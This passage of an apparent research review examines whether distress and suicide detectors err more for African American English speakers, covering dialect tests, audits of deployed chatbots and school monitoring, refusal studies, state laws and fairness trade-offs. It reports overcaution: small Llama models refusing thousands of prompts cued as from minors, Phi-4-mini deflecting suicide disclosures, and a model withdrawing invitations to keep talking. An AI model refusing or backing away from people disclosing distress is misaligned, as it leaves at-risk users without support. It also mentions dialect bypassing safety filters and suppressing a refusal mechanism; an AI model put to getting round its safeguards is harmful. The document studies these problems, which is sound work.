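The objection is well supported for exaggerated talk among young people. The most common error Qadir and colleagues recorded was labeling a real disclosure as hyperbole. The toxicity classifiers that Sabadin and colleagues describe had learned to treat emphatic profanity as harmless. Learning this helps a distress detector only if it ignores profanity and doesn't treat it as evidence that the writer is safe.

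For AAE, nobody has shown which features accompany jokes in distress data, so the objection is only a possibility. Still, the missed sadness in tweets and the misread parent both suggest that detectors will miss cases. Falsely detected anger would lead to false alarms only in detectors that treat anger as a warning sign. On this evidence, anyone who assumes that the toxicity result carries over unchanged may look for false alarms when the problem is missed cases.

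### Tests that state the writer's identity

Several studies come closer to distress detection by telling a language model who wrote a message. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) used an existing method to test eight models this way. They added one cue about gender, ethnicity or age to each text and measured how much each model's accuracy changed.

Two of Mekky and colleagues' datasets concern mental health. One classifies social media posts by the cause of the writer's troubles, and the other classifies short messages by the everyday source of stress. They call the second task "suicide risk detection," but a model can correctly identify exams as the source of a student's stress without detecting whether the student is in danger.

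For the five models tested through online services, including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, no cue changed the F1 score by more than 3 points out of 100. On the first dataset, GPT-4.1 lost 1.7 to 2.8 points with every cue, including "adult" and "Western." The drop was similar across groups, which suggests that the extra words lowered the score more than any prejudice did.

By contrast, two small Llama models' F1 scores on the second dataset fell by about 35 points when the cue was "minor," mainly because the models refused to answer. The larger of the two refused more than 9,900 times across the whole test. A school that screened pupils' writing with such a model could get no verdict on many messages. Unless its software flagged refusals, each refusal about a pupil at risk would be a missed case.

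The results provide little evidence about speakers of AAE. The ethnicity cues in the mental health tests were Western, Arab and Asian, so the tests did not even label any writer as Black.

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) studied race in AI replies, not in crisis flags. The researchers had GPT-4 guess the race of people posting on 26 Reddit forums about mental health, then write a reply to each post. Software rated the replies for empathy. Replies to people GPT-4 classified as Black scored 2% to 13% lower than replies to people whose race it could not guess, though another passage in the paper gives the upper figure as 15%.

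The gap mostly disappeared in a controlled test. The researchers took 11 posts that didn't hint at the writer's identity and added either a direct statement, such as the writer's race, or a cultural hint, such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's replies averaged about 0.50 for empathy when the added detail suggested a Black writer and 0.51 when it suggested a white one. The gap in the real posts may come from what people wrote about rather than GPT-4's guess about their race. But with only 11 original posts, the test could have missed a small effect of race.

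Human replies on Reddit showed a similar gap, at 0.447 for posters taken to be Black and 0.503 for those taken to be white. GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from people, or GPT-4 and the human repliers may have responded to the same differences in content.

Later studies do not settle the question. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (2025) found differences by demographic group in the mental health answers of four newer models. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), non-white participants rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to people with post-traumatic stress as slightly more empathetic than white participants did (3.81 against 3.53), though the difference could be due to chance. Empathy scores are also a poor substitute for detection error rates, because a chatbot can reply coldly to a message that its detector correctly flagged, or warmly to one that the detector missed.

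### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

Writing in AAE changes the words that the detector scores, while adding "I am a Black man" to a message only states a fact about the writer and leaves the rest of the message unchanged. A model could ignore that stated fact and still misread an affectionate "his ass" as hostile.

Haq and Saldías describe work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt named the group but negative ones when only dialect implied it. Safety training may widen this difference, because developers can train a model to be careful around the word "Black" without affecting how it responds to the verb forms of a dialect.

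Haq and Saldías compared the two kinds of signal directly. They gave two open models, Qwen and Gemma, about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia to complete. In some versions, the user stated a race or nationality along with a job. In others, the user stated neither but wrote the instruction in AAE or Singlish. Qwen never refused. The table shows how often Gemma avoided the task, usually by chatting or asking for the full prompt.

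| Version of the prompt | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| User states that he is Black | 630 |
| Instruction in AAE | 116 |
| Instruction in Singlish | 16 |
| General American English, no identity stated | 95 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect lets users bypass safety filters. The counts support a narrower conclusion for AAE, because it drew slightly more evasive replies than the plain prompt with no stated identity. Most of the difference from the count of 630 comes from leaving out the personal statement, not from adding the dialect. Only 38 refusals in the whole experiment were outright policy refusals, so many of the evasive replies may have been confusion about the task.

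The experiment did not involve distress, and its dialect was artificial and limited to one line of instruction to keep the task constant. But it shows that a model can respond very differently to a stated identity and to a dialect associated with it. A reassuring result on labeled posts, like the one for the larger models in *HALF*, therefore cannot replace a test on dialect.

### An audit that could settle the question

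A direct test would independently vary whether the writer is in distress, whether the message is in AAE or General American English, whether it contains swearing, and whether it contains a joke. These four variables give 16 kinds of message. Auditors would run a detector on all of them, at the threshold its operator uses in practice, and compare error rates.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
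| Harmless messages in each dialect, without swearing or jokes | Does dialect alone cause false alarms? |
| Harmless messages with and without swearing, in each dialect | Does swearing cause false alarms, and more of them in AAE? |
| Distressed messages with and without a joke | Do jokes hide distress? |
| Distressed messages in each dialect | Does the detector miss more people who write in AAE? |

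No existing collection allows all these comparisons. The closest, the Singaporean prompts from Tan and colleagues, lacks General American English versions.

People who speak the dialect should write the messages, because testing a detector on machine translations shows only how it handles translated text. For the half written in distress, auditors could ask people to donate messages they had already sent, as the Instagram participants did, so that nobody has to imagine a crisis. People who speak both dialects could then reword each message in the other dialect without changing its meaning. The donors could also report how they had felt at the time, which no reader can know from the text.

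Clinicians from the same speech community as the writers would label the messages without seeing the detector's scores. Clinical training alone may not prevent misreading. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2025) examined notes on about 29,000 patients and found the highest share of negative sentences, 24% on average, for patients recorded as Black or as "Some Other Race." Differences between groups explained only about 0.2% of the variation and could reflect the patients' conditions, so the finding is more a reason for caution than proof of bias. Clinicians from the same community will also disagree with each other, so each message needs at least two of them.

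The number of messages depends mainly on how small a gap the auditors want to detect. For two groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

messages. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. For false positive rates of 1% and 2%, the bracket is 0.0295 and the divisor 0.0001, which gives about 2,300 harmless messages per group. For missed-case rates of 10% and 20%, the answer is about 200 distressed messages per group.

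An audit that only compared the two dialects overall would therefore need about 5,000 messages. To make the same comparisons between individual kinds of message, it would need 2,300 for each of the eight harmless kinds and 200 for each of the eight distressed kinds, or 20,000 in total. Testing whether swearing adds more false alarms in AAE than in General American English requires comparing two gaps, which roughly doubles the number of messages needed of each kind.

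These figures hold only if the messages are independent, but messages by the same person resemble each other. If each writer contributed 20 messages and the detector's errors within a writer had a correlation of 0.05, the required number of messages would almost double, from 2,300 to about 4,500. Using matched versions of the same message would reduce that number, and auditors could estimate the reduction from a pilot study.

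Sabadin and colleagues give smaller sample sizes for moderation systems because they look for larger gaps. Where the usual error rate is 10%, they calculate that 200 cases per language or dialect are enough to detect an error rate 10 percentage points higher, and 800 are enough to detect one 5 points higher. They also recommend randomly shuffling the dialect labels many times, while keeping related messages together, to see how large a gap arises by chance.

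At one minute per message, two clinicians would need about 670 hours in total to each label all 20,000 messages. That is a lot of work for a university team but very little for a company whose detector screens millions of people.

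## Detectors in use and what a wrong flag costs

The consequences of a flag for the writer depend mostly on who runs the detector. A chatbot may show a helpline number or alert a parent, a school may call a pupil to the office, and a social platform may ask the police to visit someone at home. Operators publish little about how often their flags are wrong, so most of the evidence comes from outside tests, news reports and one company's audit of its own product.

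### What chatbot companies do after a flag

A teenager can link a ChatGPT account to a parent's. If the software detects signs of self-harm and human reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert. OpenAI expects some false alarms but would rather alert a parent wrongly than stay silent (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). For adults who have named a trusted contact, it aims to finish the human review in under an hour.

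Reviewers have little time. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Only users who have linked a parent or named a contact can set off an alert, which shortens the queue considerably. But a reviewer may know little about how a user normally talks, and could misread a dark joke just as the software did.

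Anthropic uses a classifier to bring up a helpline banner, and separately tests how Claude replies. The test messages include some that show clear risk, harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, and ambiguous messages, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model replied appropriately 94% of the time in longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders, so it is unclear how much the model's behavior changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on the company's standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing. These tests grade replies, so they don't measure how often the classifier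 is wrong.

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models had improved a lot with users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggled with requests for creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Such requests can hide distress much as a joke can. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes even when the user's distress was apparent.

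A chatbot that recognizes distress may still fail to act on it, and better detection would not fix that failure. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, describes a Scale AI test in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correctly identified a crisis but failed to refer the user to help in 35% of conversations.

### Two parental alerts in 450 prompts

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested it that autumn with 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. Parents received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, and neither was repeated as the conversations continued (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's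 Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

The system did not necessarily miss 249 cases. The psychiatrists judged whether a prompt called for a crisis resource, which is a lower bar than contacting a parent, and a single alert can cover a whole conversation.

The Youth AI Safety Institute also ran tests on more than a dozen newly created accounts. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly, for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, which suggests that they depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, the system could miss a teenager who opens a new account in a crisis. Weeks of dark jokes might also eventually set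 off an alert, though the institute did not test this.

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. It said that linking two accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. This doesn't settle the dispute, because three hours could still fall within OpenAI's "several."

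The institute also found that, after the launch, ChatGPT's own replies missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. The linking delay is a poor explanation for this result. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though the institute says it has full editorial independence.

Both results point to missed cases rather than false alarms, and both come from conversations in which the danger was explicit. The test did not examine how the alerts handle slang, exaggeration or dialect, where the software has less information to use.

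### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The most detailed count of errors in a deployed product covers Ash, a mental health support chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Slingshot's chatbot, Ash, has two safeguards. Slingshot trained the chatbot itself to recognize risk and offer crisis resources. The second safeguard is a separate classifier, in which a fast model picks out user messages that might be relevant and a slower language model checks them. If the slower model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

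For the audit, the researchers had another language model judge each conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that this model had flagged but the live classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the audit judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
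| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and no crisis resources from the chatbot | 3 | 0 |

The live classifier missed 80 conversations that psychologists confirmed. Nobody reviewed the 456 it flagged. If all of those were correct, it missed 80 out of 536, or about 15%, and if some were false alarms, it missed a larger share. The chatbot still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations.

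Stamatis and colleagues put the whole system's failure rate at 0.38%, or 3 failures in 800 flagged conversations, but at least 264 of those conversations contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Among the 80 confirmed conversations that the classifier missed, the chatbot also failed in 3, or nearly 4%. The second rate is a better guide to how much protection the chatbot adds when the classifier fails.

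Some of the misses involved unusual wording. In one of the three complete failures, the user wrote only the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" near the end of the conversation. Another user invented a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger. When this user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not react. The chatbot had been given the code, so it interpreted the messages correctly and offered help.

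The audit contains less information about false alarms. Psychologists read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6. The audit judge had flagged all 6 and 5 others, so almost half of its flags were wrong, although its false positive rate was under 1%. On a general chatbot, where such conversations are rarer, far more of its flags would be wrong than right. These figures describe the audit judge, not the classifier that triggers the banner. With only 6 real cases, they are compatible with a judge that misses as many as 46% of such conversations.

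In September, the researchers sent a conversation to psychologists if the judge had flagged it even once in four attempts, and the psychologists found nothing in 231 of 276. That was more false positives than they could keep reviewing, so in December the researchers raised the threshold to three flags out of four. Any company that relies on human review faces the same pressure to raise its threshold.

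Stamatis and colleagues report error rates for all users together, so readers cannot tell from the audit whether the rates differed by dialect or race. The users had also chosen a mental health app and agreed to share their conversations, and they may describe distress more openly than other people do.

### School monitoring

Schools in the United States use services such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to scan what pupils write, search for and read on school accounts and devices. Gaggle's staff screen what its software flags before alerting the school.

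In 2025, the Associated Press obtained records of Gaggle's alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months, and school officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues. More than 200 were false alarms over homework. The records cover violence, drugs and other concerns as well as self-harm, so they don't give a false alarm rate for distress alone. They do show that most alerts can be wrong even after human screening, at least in school officials' judgment.

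The same investigation found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for psychiatric evaluation. Some of those pupils may have needed it, but hospitalization is a severe response to a joke. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke about violence in a monitored chat, and she spent the night in jail. In a 2022 survey, *Hidden Harms*, the Center for Democracy and Technology found that 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring software knew of a student whom police had contacted because of a flag.

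Monitoring may also discourage pupils from looking for help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Red Flag Machine* (2023) that GoGuardian had flagged visits to counseling and therapy websites. A pupil who learns that visiting these sites alerts the school may stop visiting them.

None of these investigations counted missed cases or compared false alarms between pupils who write in AAE and those who write in General American English.

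### Referral to emergency services

Facebook introduced software in 2017 to find posts and live videos that suggest a risk of suicide. The company's reviewers can ask local police to check on the person who posted. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. That number includes no follow-up, so readers cannot tell from it how many of those people were in danger or how many others the software missed.

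Chatbot companies have been more reluctant. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. The company did refer some threats against other people. A month later, it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life seemed to be in immediate danger and it could not reach the parents.

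A police visit can save someone who has already acted on a suicidal thought, but it is at best frightening for someone who was only joking, and it may reveal private conversations to family or neighbors. Police in the United States fatally shoot Black people at more than twice the rate of white people, according to a decade-long *Washington Post* database. Even if a detector raised false alarms equally often for everyone, the resulting police visits would be more dangerous for some people than for others. If detectors also wrongly flag AAE more often, which nobody has measured, the two disadvantages would multiply.

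### When a chatbot backs away

Even if no one outside the conversation is told about a flag, it may cause a chatbot to switch to a scripted reply and a list of phone numbers, or to stop discussing the subject.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model withdraws as signs of risk accumulate. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one per message. The therapists labeled 829 replies.

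Almost all of the model's replies expressed empathy and urged the client to seek support, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking. By the seventh message, an invitation was 16% as likely as at the start, and its estimated probability was 0.8% if the client had just disclosed past self-harm. Replies became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on, so the drop in invitations was not simply a failure to keep track of the danger.

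The experiment cannot show whether the model invited users to continue less often because the risk factors accumulated or because the conversation grew longer. Every message added a risk factor, and there were no long conversations about harmless subjects for comparison. The experiment also tested only one model, from early 2025, which is well behind current chatbots.

Outright refusal seems to be a problem with only some models. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, compared with 9.5% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3% to 7% for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the other models hardly ever refused or deflected.

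In one experiment, which resembles a detector passing its flag to a chatbot, the researchers labeled each post with the signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm it contained. The models then engaged more, but their replies did not reliably become safer and sometimes became worse, as measured by a checklist of problems such as overlooking the person's distress. Clinicians' instructions on how to respond reduced both refusals and problems in the replies. A correct flag is evidently of limited use to a chatbot without guidance on how to act on it.

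Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals by comparing models' internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide. They used the average difference as a measure of the tendency to refuse. Their analysis suggests a model may refuse a disclosure of suicidal thoughts through the same mechanism it uses to refuse a dangerous request. Suppressing that mechanism in two models made them engage more, but in several cases their replies also became riskier.

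All the posts in that experiment came from datasets about suicide or self-harm, so it does not show how a model treats someone it has wrongly flagged. Common Sense Media (2026) praised Claude for holding firm when testers who had signaled a crisis pushed back or tried to change the subject. Holding firm protects a user who is hiding real distress, but a user wrongly flagged for joking about a deadline could have a hard time convincing the chatbot that it was a joke.

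People often turn to chatbots because talking to them feels private and free of judgment. Someone who gets a cold or scripted reply to a dark joke may decide not to mention a real suicidal thought later. A false alarm can therefore lead to a missed case, although researchers have not measured how often this happens.

### Weighing one error against the other

A missed case can end in a death, and many people would accept a great many false alarms to prevent one. How many they should accept depends on what follows the flag. Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a correct flag prevents harm worth *M*, and the person is at risk with probability *p*. Flagging does more good than harm when

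*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If the harm prevented (*M*) is 999 times the harm a false alarm does, as may be plausible for a helpline banner, the operator should flag anyone whose risk is above 0.1%. If it is only 9 times as great, as it might be for a police visit, the operator should flag only people whose risk is above 10%. These ratios are invented, and *M* has to account for how often a banner or a visit prevents nothing.

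The formula shows why a false positive rate that is tolerable for a banner may be unacceptable for a police visit. If an unneeded police visit does twice as much harm in one community as elsewhere, and a needed visit does the same amount of good, the risk that justifies sending police rises from 10% to about 18%. An operator can apply these thresholds only if its scores are calibrated within each group. If dialect inflates a person's score, the operator will send police to people whose real risk is below the threshold it chose.

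### What state laws require

US states have begun to require detection without saying how accurate it must be. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson counts nearly a dozen states whose recent laws require companion chatbot operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct users to crisis resources. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but individuals can also sue in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington.

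Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods" of detection but do not define the term. Connecticut's law instead refers to "clinical best practices and expertise," which is no more precise. Hanson knows of no highly accurate, widely validated way to predict suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings, so operators have to guess what a regulator will accept. An operator could cite some evidence for a keyword list, a classifier that scores well on Reddit posts or a clinician's questionnaire.

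The laws may also encourage false alarms. An operator that fears a lawsuit over a death has good reason to lower its threshold for flagging users, because a false alarm is much less likely to end up in court. Privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut create the opposite incentive by restricting companies' use of inferred health data, which includes a guess that a user is suicidal. Hanson also points out that models still miss passive suicidal thoughts. In one test, a chatbot mistook a user's remark about wondering about death lately for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

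Most of the laws require operators to report totals, usually the number of referrals to crisis services. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, starting in July 2027. These totals don't distinguish correct referrals from false alarms, and they leave out missed cases. An operator could issue more referrals because its detector improved, because it lowered the threshold, or because more of its users were in trouble.

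None of the requirements Hanson describes covers error rates by race, dialect or any other group. To calculate them, an operator would have to find out or infer each user's group, in addition to making the mental health inferences that privacy laws already restrict. If a detector missed twice as many people in one speech community as in another, its operator could comply fully with the current reporting rules without finding out.

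## Adjusting detection to different speech communities

A company that finds its detector makes more errors in one speech community than in another can change the labels the detector learns from, the threshold for a flag, or the scores. It can also change the standard it compares each user with, or what happens after a flag.

| Proposal | Must the software know a user's group? | Tested on distress data? |
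|---|---|---|
| Labels from in-group annotators or the writers themselves | No | Hardly; mostly on emotion and hate speech |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Yes | Apparently not |
| Calibration within many overlapping groups | Only if identity defines the groups | Apparently not |
| Personal baseline | No | On changes in mood, but not by dialect |
| Follow-up question before an alert | No | In clinics, but apparently not as a filter for chatbot alerts |

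### Labels from people who know the speech

The people who label suicide data often have no special knowledge of how the writers talk. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), a computer science academic and four undergraduates graded Reddit posts using criteria that psychologists had validated. Annotators for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of test posts about mental health crises, withheld a label unless the signs were clear. Under that rule, a post that hints at distress through a joke or a local idiom may be labeled as showing no crisis, and a detector that misses the distress is then scored as correct.

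Expert review may not catch these mistakes. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), two experts reviewed only the tweets on which crowdworkers had disagreed. *CRADLE Bench* had a psychologist recheck 131 of its 600 test posts because the human labels differed from those of two language models. If all the crowdworkers misread a phrase in the same way, or the annotators and the models did, no expert would check the label.

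One remedy is to use in-group annotators. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Three people of the user's age group, gender and race then labeled each post, as did three people who differed from the user in at least two of these traits. Measured against the users' own labels, the in-group annotators had an average F1 of 0.32 and the outsiders 0.28. Five language models averaged 0.40, but in-group annotators matched or outperformed them on sadness and grief, which matter most for distress detection. All the scores were low partly because there were 28 possible labels.

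Li and colleagues found only a small advantage for in-group annotators, but they matched people by demographics rather than dialect, and a shared dialect may matter more. Dorn and colleagues found that emotion models generally agreed more with outsiders than with fluent speakers of African American English (AAE), including on anger. A test that used only outsiders' labels would therefore have overstated how well the models matched AAE speakers' judgments.

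The main objection is that a few annotators cannot represent a whole community. One person labeled 24% of the AAE-heavy tweets in that study. Native speakers also disagree about what is harmless. In the multilingual hate speech tests that Sabadin and colleagues used, French annotators labeled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

Belonging to a community may also not be enough if annotators don't think about their own experience as they work. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a way to prompt this reflection, in which annotators read a short scenario, discuss their experience of its theme in a guided conversation, and receive a first-person summary to consult while they label. An experiment with 104 people compares this method with a control task on ambiguous hate speech. Preparing annotators this way for suicide data could mean asking them to relive their own crises,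 which might harm them.

The people who write the messages know things that no annotator can. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) had ten language models read Instagram messages donated by 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts, then predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires about their online lives. The models predicted visible events, such as hostile treatment by peers, better than whether the adolescents felt supported. They often treated a kind message as proof that its recipient felt supported, even when the recipient reported otherwise.

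Young people can label their own messages. In *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), LGBTQ+ participants flagged 1,468 messages as unsafe in conversations totaling 216,332 messages. But writers may not recognize or admit distress, and someone who hides suicidal thoughts from their family may hide them from researchers too. In Ali and colleagues' study of Instagram messages, young people marked only 12 conversations as self-injury, and Li and colleagues found that some writers labeled their plainly emotional posts "neutral."

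Researchers can keep annotators' disagreements, whoever does the labeling. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes perspectivism, a movement whose researchers publish every annotator's label and test models against the individual labels. Averaging the labels is simpler. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of Yoruba sentences labeled for sarcasm, gives each sentence the mean of three yes-or-no judgments. The annotators disagreed on about 16% of the sentences, which have values between 0 and 1.

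Suppose two outsiders read a message as a joke and the one annotator who speaks the writer's dialect reads it as sincere. A majority vote records no distress, while an average records 0.33. The average shows that the annotators disagreed but not why, so the data should also record who gave each label. Blum and colleagues resolved every disagreement on the posts that both of their annotators labeled, which raised kappa to 1.00 but removed any sign of which posts were ambiguous.

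*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that training on averaged labels does not necessarily raise F1 but can produce probabilities that better reflect the annotators' uncertainty. In distress detection, a value of 0.33 would mean that a third of the annotators saw distress, not that the writer has a one-in-three chance of being in danger.

Suicide researchers have made little use of any of this. Tan and colleagues came closest when they recorded how individual peer-support workers and clinicians in Singapore labeled the same prompts. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), one psychiatrist graded 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, and two others also graded 20 of them. The three never differed by more than one level on the four-level scale. But all three work in the same hospital department, so their agreement does not show that they would understand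 an unfamiliar dialect.

### Separate thresholds

A company could also give each group its own threshold, without retraining the detector, so that every group has the same false positive rate. This works best when a dialect shifts all its speakers' scores by the same amount, because moving the threshold by that amount cancels the shift.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not at risk in one community and misses 10% of those who are. In a second community, the dialect raises the scores of people who are not at risk by 0.27 of a standard deviation, so the detector wrongly flags 2% of them. The company raises the second community's threshold until the detector wrongly flags only 1% of them. The effect on missed cases depends on how the dialect affects the scores of people at risk. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves and that 150 of the 100,000 people in the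 second community are at risk.

| The dialect's effect on the scores of people at risk | Missed at the shared threshold | Missed at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Raises them by the same amount | 9 | 15 |
| Leaves them unchanged | 15 | 23 |
| Lowers them by the same amount | 23 | 34 |

The new threshold always prevents about 1,000 false alarms. If the dialect raises all scores equally, both communities end up with the same error rates, although 6 more people at risk go unnoticed in the second. If it lowers the scores of people at risk, the second community already had more missed cases than the first, and the new threshold adds 11 more. Emotion models detect too much anger and too little sadness in AAE, which suggests that this could happen with that dialect. Sabadin and colleagues advise developers not to consider a fix for one community's false positives finished until they have measured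 how it affects that community's protection.

If a detector is worse at telling who is at risk in one speech community than in another, no choice of threshold can give both communities the same rates of false alarms and missed cases unless the company makes the detector perform worse for the second community.

An earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a paper on criminal risk scores, also points out that rates can be equal across large groups but unequal within them. For example, a community with a false positive rate of 1% might have a rate of 0.5% among the four-fifths who seldom swear and 3% among the fifth who swear a lot. Equalizing the overall rates of different communities would do little for the people who swear a lot.

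Researchers have apparently not tried separate thresholds on distress data. Separate thresholds would clearly help with the toxicity classifier that scored harmless sentences far higher in Portuguese than in French. In depression detection, Junias and colleagues instead tried to equalize error rates by changing the training, which produced many more false alarms.

### Why precision and both error rates cannot all match

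Even a company that could set its error rates freely could not always equalize both precision and error rates across groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its precision was similar for Black and white defendants, but *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) recounts that it wrongly classified Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. Chouldechova proved that when groups' base rates differ, a tool with equal precision must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

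The proof uses only the definitions of the rates. If *p* is the base rate, *PPV* the precision, *FPR* the false positive rate and *FNR* the false negative rate, then

*FPR* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*).

Correctly flagged people make up *p* × (1 − *FNR*) of the population, where *p* is the base rate and *FNR* is the false negative rate. Multiplying this by (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV*, where *PPV* is precision, gives the share of the population who are false alarms. Dividing that share by 1 − *p* gives the false positive rate, the proportion of people not at risk who are flagged. Under this formula, two groups with the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates have different false positive rates.

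Suppose the base rate of distress is 0.15% in one community and 0.30% in another, each with 100,000 people. The company can match any two of the three quantities across the communities.

| | At risk | Caught | False alarms | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 150 | 135 | 990 | 12% | 1% | 10% |
| Second, both error rates matched | 300 | 270 | 989 | 21% | 1% | 10% |
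| Second, precision and false negative rate matched | 300 | 270 | 1,980 | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| Second, precision and false positive rate matched | 300 | 135 | 989 | 12% | 1% | 55% |

All three quantities can match only if the base rates are equal or the detector raises no false alarms.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

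- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who score 20%, 20% are really at risk.
- Balance for people at risk: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for everyone else: their average score is also the same in both groups.

A short calculation shows the conflict. Let *x* be the average score of people at risk in a group and *y* the average score of everyone else in it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and therefore *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different base rates, the equation holds for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

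Of precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, precision is probably the best one to leave unequal between communities in distress detection. The two error rates determine a person's chance of being wrongly flagged or missed, whereas unequal precision mainly means that reviewers find more of their alerts justified in one community than in the other.

Unequal error rates do not prove that a detector is biased. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecast that gives each winter day an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another. It rains on 8 days out of 10 in the first city and 2 out of 10 in the second, as predicted. The forecast is further off on sunny days in the first city, where it gave an 80% chance of rain, than on sunny days in the second, where it gave 20%, although the forecaster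 did nothing wrong.

A company would need to know how common distress is in each speech community to distinguish uncertainty from bias in its detector. There are no reliable figures by dialect, and estimates based on labeled messages could be wrong because the labelers may have misread the dialect.

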